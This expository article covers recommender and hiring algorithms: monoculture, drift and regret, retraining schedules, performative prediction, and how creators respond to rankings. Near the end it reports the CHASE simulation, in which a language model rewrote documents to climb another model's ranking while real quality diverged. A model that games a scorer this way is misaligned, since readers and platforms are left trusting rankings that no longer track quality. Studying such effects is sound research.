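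The effect can be small. In one example with three candidates, the total quality of hires was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms, the average fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, and doesn't occur in one widely used model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it analyses.

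Individual applicants can still suffer badly. If five firms each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five reject that person about 0.03% of the time. If they share one algorithm with the same error rate, all five reject that person 20% of the time. A shared algorithm can also make every firm fail at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the view that lenders' increasingly similar methods of assessing credit failed in this way when the economy changed.

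### A specialist and a generalist

In the simplest example of changing conditions, a specialist scores 10 in condition one and 0 in condition two, while a generalist scores 6 in both. If condition one has probability p, the specialist scores 10p on average, so it beats the generalist only when p is above 0.6.

A company might train a system on a year in which condition one held 90% of the time. The specialist would lead 9 to 6, and choosing it would be correct. If condition one held only half the time the next year, the specialist would trail 5 to 6, although neither option had changed.

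A second specialist might score 0 in condition one and 10 in condition two. If a user needs only one good item, a list containing both specialists scores 10 in either condition. A mixed list of comedies and documentaries had the same advantage for a viewer whose mood the service couldn't predict. If there is room for only one item, the system has to detect which condition holds and switch.

Suppose the conditions alternate every ten weeks and the system takes r weeks to notice each change. It earns nothing during those weeks and 10 per week afterwards, so its weekly average is 10 − r. Switching therefore beats the generalist if the system notices each change within four weeks, but a system that takes five weeks would do better to keep the generalist throughout.

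### Following a moving target

Drift is change over time in the data or preferences that a system was fitted to. In music, it can come from the seasons, new releases, or a listener who stops commuting and starts working at home. It can be sudden or gradual, and old conditions can return, as they do each Christmas.

Researchers often judge a system by its regret as conditions change, meaning how much worse it did than a benchmark. Static regret compares it with the best single option for the whole period, chosen with hindsight. Dynamic regret compares it with the best option at each moment.

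Over 100 weeks split equally between the two conditions, the generalist yields 600 and each specialist yields 500. The generalist is the best single option, so a system that always chose it would have a static regret of zero. Switching between the specialists at exactly the right times would yield 1,000, so the same system would have a dynamic regret of 400. A company that measured only static regret would miss this possible gain.

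*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which the environment changes only once. A system chooses a number x in each of T periods. Its loss per period is x² in the first half and x² − 2x in the second, so the best choice is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed choice is ½, and its loss is 0.25 above the minimum in every period. The total excess, called dynamic regret, is T ÷ 4, which grows with the number of periods.

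The researchers then asked how much change a system can keep up with. They measured total change, V, by adding up the largest change in any option's cost from each period to the next. Their results cover bowl-shaped (convex) costs that the system observes imperfectly. Some methods can guarantee that the average loss per period shrinks towards zero if V grows more slowly than T, but no method can if V grows in proportion to T.

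Total change doesn't have to stop for tracking to work. It can include large jumps if they become rare enough, or constant movement if the steps keep getting smaller. In one of the settings they studied, the lowest average loss that any method can guarantee is proportional to

(V ÷ T)^⅓

so halving this loss requires an eightfold reduction in change per period.

This result describes the worst case over a very long time. A music service whose listeners' tastes shift every month will fall a little behind after each shift, but it may lose very little if it catches up within two days. A model that includes the date can also account for predictable changes such as Christmas, even though the total change from repeated Christmases grows without limit.

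### How quickly a music recommender becomes outdated

*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) measured drift on a music and podcast service, using about 10,000 people's listening histories from 2015 to 2025. The researchers trained a recommender on all the data from before January 2022 and then, without updating it, tested how well it predicted what people played next.

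The table shows the model's performance relative to the start. NDCG@10 is higher when the model puts the item someone played nearer the top of its first ten suggestions. The hit rate measures only whether the item is among those ten.

| Time since training | NDCG@10 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1 year | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 3 years | 0.69 | 0.63 |

About two-thirds of the first year's fall in NDCG@10 happened within a month. After three years, the model had lost more than a third of its hits. This doesn't show that people's tastes changed by a third, because the model had learned nothing about songs released after its training. It would have done worse even if everyone still liked the same kinds of music.

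Drift also affects which recommender is best. *MEMOIR* (2026) compares a new recommender with existing ones on Amazon reviews, grouping users by how much their behaviour changed. The new system ranked items best for the users who changed most and those who changed least. For the middle group, which contained half of all users, an older system called UniSRec did better on every measure. The overall averages were nearly tied, which hid these differences. The study's measure of drift is imperfect for shopping, because someone who buys a laptop and then a coat may have the same tastes and just not need another laptop.

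Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, argue that the usual test, which trains and measures a model once, shows its performance at only one point in time. They propose also measuring how quickly a recommender adapts when it is retrained and how well it keeps older patterns. For example, a music recommender that adapts fully to December's listening may have to relearn in January the patterns it had learned by November.

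### When retraining and broader goals are enough

A company can respond to these problems by retraining often and adding missing goals to the score. In the Spotify study, retraining every six months on a random fifth of the new data recovered 38% of the accuracy lost after one year, measured against retraining on all of it. Choosing that fifth more carefully recovered 72% after one year and 78% after three. The best method selected listening histories similar to recent ones while limiting how many resembled each other. In an earlier comparison, a mixture of the most and least similar histories worked better than top-k selection, which takes only the most similar.

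How often to retrain depends on how fast things change. Besbes and colleagues analyse a simple method that restarts a standard learning algorithm every Δ periods. If the algorithm's static regret over Δ periods is √Δ, the method's total loss is at most

(T ÷ Δ) × √Δ + 2 × Δ × V

The first part is the loss from repeatedly learning from little data, and the second is the loss from relying on old data. The maximum loss for 4,000 periods is as follows.

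| Restart every | Total change V = 1 | Total change V = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 periods | 850 | 1,200 |
| 100 periods | 600 | 2,000 |
| 400 periods | 1,000 | 6,600 |

Restarting every 25 periods is worse than restarting every 100 when conditions change little, because the system keeps discarding useful evidence, but it is better when they change more. The best interval depends on V, which a company rarely knows in advance. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) describes a method that gets close to the best possible result without knowing V, under some further assumptions about the costs.

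Companies can also retrain whenever monitoring software detects drift, which *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls informed retraining, rather than periodic retraining on a schedule. *When to Retrain* (2026) found that informed retraining often did worse than scheduled retraining in simulations with a limited retraining budget. After a sudden change, accuracy averaged 70.3% with a fixed schedule and about 61% to 62% with two methods that reacted to errors or detected drift. The schedule's advantage was larger when change was gradual. When conditions kept switching back and forth, the reactive methods did better, because a schedule matched the switches only by chance.

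Retraining therefore works well if conditions last much longer than the system takes to detect a change and learn from it. It can't prepare a system for a condition that has never appeared in the data, and it doesn't solve monoculture if every firm retrains the same shared algorithm. It also assumes that the change comes from outside rather than from the system's own choices.

Broadening a score helps when the original left out something that people care about and the company can measure. With fixed weights, some option will still score highest, though several may tie. But a top-scoring option is best only according to those weights, and people who weigh clicks and satisfaction differently can reasonably disagree.

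A company can also make resilience one of its goals, for example by choosing the option with the best result under the worst conditions. That rule selects the generalist, because its lowest payment is 6 and the specialist's is 0. However, the rule doesn't account for how likely each condition is. If condition two had only a 1% probability, the specialist would pay 9.9 on average, but the rule would still select the generalist.

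## When the system's own choices change what is best

Outside events can change a system's environment, but so can the system's own choices. If a video app predicts that someone will like a video and puts it at the top of the screen, the placement makes that person more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction true. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends drivers there, the extra traffic fills the road and helps make the prediction false.

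### Two meanings of the best model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) formalised this problem in *Performative Prediction*. Standard machine learning theory assumes a fixed source of data, and the best model is the one with the lowest average loss (a measure of prediction error) on data from that source. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model is in use.

A bank may charge higher interest to applicants it considers risky. The higher payments make those customers more likely to default, so the bank's later records partly reflect its own predictions.

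Perdomo and colleagues describe this with a distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. If L(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D, there are two ways for a model to be the best:

- A stable point is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′.
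- A performative optimum has the lowest loss once the effect of deployment counts, so L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

The definitions of a stable point and an optimum differ only in the data used to judge the alternatives. Every alternative to a stable point is judged on the data that the current model produced, while each alternative to an optimum is judged on the data that it would produce itself. A company that retrains on its latest records makes only the first comparison.

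### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The coin can stand for a click on a football video. A model predicts that football fans will click with probability 0.5 + θ and other people with probability 0.5 − θ. The app shows the video more prominently to people with higher predictions, so the true probability for fans is

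0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2θ

and for everyone else it is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2θ. The 0.1 is the difference that would exist without any feedback, and the 0.2 is the strength of the feedback.

Retraining sets θ to the difference in the latest data, so the new θ is 0.1 + (0.2 × the old θ). Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.1, 0.12, 0.124 and 0.1248, approaching the stable point of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.125.

With squared error as the loss, the average loss after deployment is

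0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.6θ²

which is lowest at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.2), or about 0.167. That is the performative optimum.

| Model | θ | Predicted clicks, fans | Actual clicks, fans | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0.1 | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable point | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Performative optimum | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The predictions with the lowest loss are too high for fans and too low for everyone else. Exaggerating the difference between the groups makes the actual difference larger, so clicks become slightly easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration raises it.

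Retraining never reaches this model and would move away from it if the company started there. On the data collected at θ = 0.167, a θ of 0.133 has a lower loss, 0.2322. Once the company deploys 0.133, people respond to the new predictions and the loss is actually 0.2340. Further retraining lowers θ to 0.125.

The two models differ in loss by only 0.001 here. If the feedback strength were 0.35 instead of 0.2, the stable point would be about 0.154 and the optimum about 0.333, and the difference in loss would be roughly nine times as large.

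### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if three quantities are in the right proportion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives a short version of the proof.

The first quantity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model. A loss with at least some minimum curvature everywhere is strongly convex. The second, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change, a property called smoothness. The third, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Retraining is certain to settle if

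ε < γ ÷ β

If θ moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The slope of the loss then changes by at most ε × β, which moves the lowest point of the loss by at most ε × β ÷ γ. If this number is below 1, each round of retraining moves the model less than the previous round. If it is 0.5, the distance to the stable point at least halves each round, and after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of its original size.

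If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under similar conditions, stable points and optima lie close together, so a company with weak feedback loses little by retraining in the ordinary way.

Suppose an app forecasts congestion on a bridge, from 0 (clear) to 1 (jammed), and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. Each day the app forecasts the congestion it observed the day before. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition holds if raising the forecast by 0.1 changes congestion by less than 0.1.

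| Congestion after a forecast of θ | Stable forecast | Forecasts, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 − 0.6θ | 0.5 | 0, 0.80, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, … |
| 1 − θ | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| 1 if θ is 0.5 or less, otherwise 0 | None | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |

In the first row, the forecasts approach 0.5. In the second, a forecast of 0.5 would come true, but retraining keeps overshooting it. In the third, which uses an example from Perdomo and colleagues, all the drivers switch at once. Any forecast up to 0.5 jams the bridge and any higher forecast clears it, so no forecast can come true.

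Economists have long asked whether a public forecast can be right. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one possible forecast will come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Their argument covers the first two rows of the table but not the third, where congestion jumps.

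Such jumps are common when people act on a cut-off. Some American schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. For a student near that level, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether they get help, and so greatly change their prospects.

### Stability from a mixture of models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the problem by letting a company pick one of several models at random each time. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produced.

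On the bridge where all drivers switch at once, suppose the app announces 0.50 on a random half of days and 0.51 on the rest. The first forecast jams the bridge and the second clears it, so the average loss is 0.255. The best single forecast for the same data is 0.50, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about 0.005 of stability, and announcing 0.500 and 0.501 instead would bring it within 0.0005.

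A company can reach this mixture by training on its whole record instead of only the latest data. The app's forecast is then the average of all past congestion, and the forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. They alternate between 0.5 and a number that gets closer to 0.5 each time.

Farina and Perdomo proved a general version of this result. If an online learning algorithm, which updates as data arrive, has a total static regret of R after T rounds, then a mixture that gives all T of its models equal weight is within R ÷ T of stability. Static regret and stability are linked because both compare the models' loss with that of the best single model on the same data. Gradient descent, which makes a small correction after each round, is one algorithm that works when the loss is convex.

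The result needs no assumption about how people respond, so it covers sudden jumps in their responses and strong feedback. By contrast, finding a single stable model when feedback is strong, even if one exists, belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

However, the bridge app hasn't become more useful, because it announces roughly 0.5 every day while the bridge is always either clear or jammed. A stable mixture stops retraining from swinging between extremes, but its loss may still be high.

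Reaching stability can also require many deployments, which may be the main expense. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method uses the response to each deployment to rule out part of the remaining range of models. For a convex loss, the number of deployments it needs is roughly

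d × ln(1 ÷ tolerance)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and the tolerance is the acceptable distance from stability. Ignoring constants, a model with ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001 needs about 70 deployments. An algorithm whose distance from stability shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √T would need about a million.

This is a large improvement for small models. But a model with a million parameters would still need millions of deployments, and Farina and Perdomo proved that for very small tolerances, no method can do much better in the worst case. Large neural networks also don't have a convex loss. So the formula is more useful for a bank's simple risk model than for the whole recommender of a large platform.

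If feedback is weak enough for the original theorem to apply, the company doesn't need to keep randomising. It can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture this method finds.

### Why a stable point resembles an echo chamber

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. A better model may exist, but the company would see evidence for it only after deploying it.

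Suppose a streaming service features one genre on its home page each month and chooses whichever had the most plays the month before. When it features comedies, people play 60 comedies and 30 documentaries. When it features documentaries, they play 40 comedies and 70 documentaries. The featured genre gets the most plays in both cases, so a service that starts with comedies will keep featuring them. It will get 90 plays a month and have no data showing that featuring documentaries would get 110.

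This is like the case of the item that never gets a second chance, except that here the company has figures for every item. Documentaries look less popular because of what the service features, so collecting more data under the same policy would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The company can easily check for a stable point by retraining on its current data and seeing whether the model changes. Checking for an optimum is much harder, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, because the company must judge each alternative model on the data that model would produce. To do that, it has to try the alternatives or reliably predict how people would respond to them.

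A test on old data can even make the better choice look worse. In the football example, a company at the stable point has a loss of 0.2344. On its existing data, the optimum has a loss of 0.2361, so the company would reject it. The loss would fall to 0.2333 only after the company deployed it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss. Learning means fitting people's current behaviour better, and steering means changing their behaviour so that it is easier to predict. In the football example, the optimum fits current behaviour less well, and its lower loss comes entirely from steering.

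A company should be cautious about aiming for the performative optimum, because the loss measures prediction error, and a person who becomes more predictable isn't necessarily better off. In the school example, a student predicted to drop out may graduate because of the extra help. This counts as a prediction error even though it is what the school wanted, so a model could have a lower loss if the help failed.

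### Creators who compete for the top place

People who know how a system scores them can respond deliberately, rather than simply react to its predictions. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that an admissions model counts the books at home. On a recommender, content creators have the strongest reason to respond this way.

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, modelled this as a game between creators. They represent each user and each item as an arrow. The direction of an item's arrow is its genre, and the length is its quality. A user's score for an item is higher if the item is better or its genre is closer to the user's taste. The recommender shows each user the single item with the highest score, and a creator's profit is

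number of users who see the item − qualityᵝ

where β controls how fast the cost of quality rises. Each creator makes one item and can aim it at one group of users or try to please several. The researchers looked for an equilibrium, where no creator could earn more by changing only their own plans.

Suppose one viewer cares only about drama and another only about comedy. A film worth 1 to both needs an arrow of length √2, because the arrow has to extend 1 unit toward drama and 1 unit toward comedy. Two separate films, one for each viewer and worth 1 to that viewer, each need an arrow of length 1.

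| β | Cost of one film for both viewers | Total cost of two separate films |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

The combined film is cheaper when β is below 2 and more expensive when it is above 2. This comparison is a simplification, but it gives the same threshold as the proof. All creators make the same genre, a compromise between the two tastes, when β is below 2, and they specialise when it is above 2.

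The threshold depends on how similar the users are. If s is the similarity between two equally large groups, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical tastes, the threshold is

2 ÷ (1 − s)

A similarity of 0.5 gives a threshold of 4, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 20. Creators therefore specialise when tastes differ and an item that pleases several groups costs much more to make. Otherwise, they converge. The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold.

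With two groups of users and a limited number of creators, the researchers found that specialising creators choose from infinitely many blends of the two groups' tastes, rather than one genre for each group, because none of them knows what the others will make. Creators who all make the same genre compete by spending so much on quality that their profit falls to zero. Specialisation reduces this competition, so creators can make a profit, but users may get lower quality.

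The researchers also estimated thresholds from ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The estimated threshold generally fell as the recommender used more features to describe tastes. A platform that describes its users in more detail may therefore encourage creators to serve narrower tastes.

In this model, choosing the highest-scoring item can lead to a varied catalogue or a uniform one, depending on costs and tastes. But the model assumes that the recommender has exact information about everyone's taste, that tastes never change and that all creators face the same costs. It also assumes that a creator earns the same from a user who loves the item as from one who barely likes it.

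### Creators paid by engagement

*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) changed that last assumption. In its model, creators earn more when the people who see an item engage with it more. Quality has no cost, but each creator has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the features the recommender uses to describe content.

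The researchers proved that in any equilibrium, each creator puts all their effort into one feature. The proof assumes that every user has at least a little interest in every feature and that users' tastes vary enough. For the most common way of choosing what to show, it also assumes that enough creators are competing.

Specialising can increase a creator's engagement because the recommender shows a better-matched item more often and the people who see it engage more. Suppose one user likes only comedy and another only documentaries, and the chance of showing an item is proportional to its match with the user. Rival items have a total match of 1 with each user. A creator who makes only comedy has a match of 1 with the first user, a 50% chance of being shown and an expected engagement of 0.5. A creator who divides their effort equally has a match of 0.5 with each user and a one in three chance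 of being shown to each. Their expected engagement is 2 × 0.5 × ⅓, or about 0.33.

In a simple case where each user likes only one feature, different creators can pick different features in proportion to demand. If 70% of users want comedies and 30% want documentaries, 70 out of 100 creators make comedies and 30 make documentaries. No creator would get more engagement by switching to the other group.

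To model more realistic tastes, Acharya and colleagues ran simulations based on MovieLens ratings. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the recommender adds. The recommender almost always shows each user the best match at a low temperature and picks almost at random at a high one. Low temperatures led creators to specialise and gave both users and creators the most engagement. At the highest temperature, all creators chose the most popular feature, because the recommender was no more likely to show a niche item to the people who wanted it than to anyone else.

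This result is a warning against nearly random feeds, but it has little bearing on the case for modest exploration. Specialisation on the MovieLens data first appeared at a temperature of around 10, where a perfect match is only about 10% more likely to appear than an item with no match. A recommender that explores in 5% of views is far less random than that.

The variety also exists mainly across the catalogue, and a documentary fan may still see nothing but documentaries.

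Creators don't always settle on a plan, either. In simulations by Acharya and colleagues, creators took turns switching to their best option. The process reached equilibrium in all 360 runs at moderate and high temperatures, in 342 at the lowest temperature, and in only 269 when the recommender always showed the single best match. In the remaining runs, creators were still changing their plans when the simulation stopped.

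### When users and creators both change

In both of these models, users' tastes are fixed. But exposure may change what people want, as in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. *User-Creator Feature Dynamics in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues, combines the two effects in a model where recommendations alter users' preferences and creators alter their content so that the recommender will show it more often.

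They proved that such a system will polarise and lose diversity. Common methods of adding variety to recommendations did not prevent this, but top-k selection could. This is nearly the opposite of what happens with a single list, where top-k selection causes the narrowing and a diversity rule corrects it.

Playing listeners a wider range of music can reduce variety over time. In an invented example, music is placed on a scale from 0 to 10, with one listener and one musician at 2 and another pair at 8. If the recommender plays each listener only the closest musician, nobody has a reason to move. If it plays both musicians to both listeners, each listener hears a wider range at first, but the listeners' tastes drift towards the middle and the musicians follow them. Everyone may end up at 5, leaving less variety than before.

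The example illustrates only the loss of diversity. Lin and colleagues' result is stronger because it also shows polarisation, but it depends on how users and creators adjust. Acharya and colleagues point out that the creators in this model don't respond strategically to each other. They follow a rule for changing their content, so they can't choose to escape competition by serving a neglected audience. That choice produces specialisation in the other two models.

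The guarantee also requires tastes to keep following recommendations, which the Spotify podcast experiment gives some reason to doubt.

Close matching can harm creators in ways that these models leave out. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who choose how often to post. It finds that a recommender optimised only for users' satisfaction can make creators less willing to produce, which affects users' engagement in the long run. For example, if one comedian is always a slightly better match than another, the second may get no audience and give up. The recommender then has no other comedian to recommend if people tire of the first.

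Small audiences are especially likely to lose the content made for them. In the model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform funded by advertising profits from serving a niche only if the creators have enough ability. The platform requires even more ability when users and creators have private information, and whole categories of content may disappear. A recommender can't restore a category by re-ranking once nobody is making content for it.

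### Ranking and what people post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, applies a similar idea to social media and describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Clementson argues that this could pose serious risks even if a ranked feed has little short-term effect on its readers' opinions.

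The argument is right about the feed experiments, which can measure how ranking affects readers but will miss most of any effect on what people write. When Meta gave some users a chronological feed, they still saw posts from the same pool as everyone else, written by people whose readers mostly had ranked feeds. If 1% of a creator's audience switches to a chronological feed, the creator has almost no reason to post differently.

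Ordinary product tests have the same problem. A platform might try a new score on 1% of users and find that it works well, then discover after a full launch that creators have learned to exploit it. In performative prediction terms, the small test uses data that the old model produced.

*CHASE* (2026) simulated how content might adapt to a ranking. One language model ranked documents in six subject areas, and another rewrote them over 20 rounds to improve their rank. A third model independently judged the documents' quality. The ranking model never changed, but the features it rewarded became less aligned with those of good documents. Control runs showed that the effect came from writing for the ranking rather than from rewriting in general. The results varied considerably between subject areas. A language model that rewrites text on command may also respond to a ranking much faster and more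 single-mindedly than a person would.

Evidence about human creators is thinner. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a report that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and its payment rules. That is a change in content on a real platform, but either the algorithm or the payment rules could have caused it. If a service pays for each play, shorter songs can earn more per hour of listening even if no algorithm ranks them.

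*From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that rewarding people for sharing accurate information can reduce misinformation while maintaining engagement. Ceylan and Wood argue that social media users quickly learn to share attention-grabbing content because it attracts likes, even when it is inaccurate. This supports one part of Clementson's argument, that feedback affects what people share. But Ceylan and Wood changed the feedback people received, and a change in ranking might have a weaker effect because people can't see it directly.

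A better test would follow the same creators before and after a platform changed its ranking for everyone, and compare them with similar creators on a platform that made no change. X's release of its weights in August 2026 offers a chance to do this, because creators can now see how much more copying a post's link counts than a like. If they write for the score, posts that ask readers to copy the link should have become more common on X since then, but not on other platforms.
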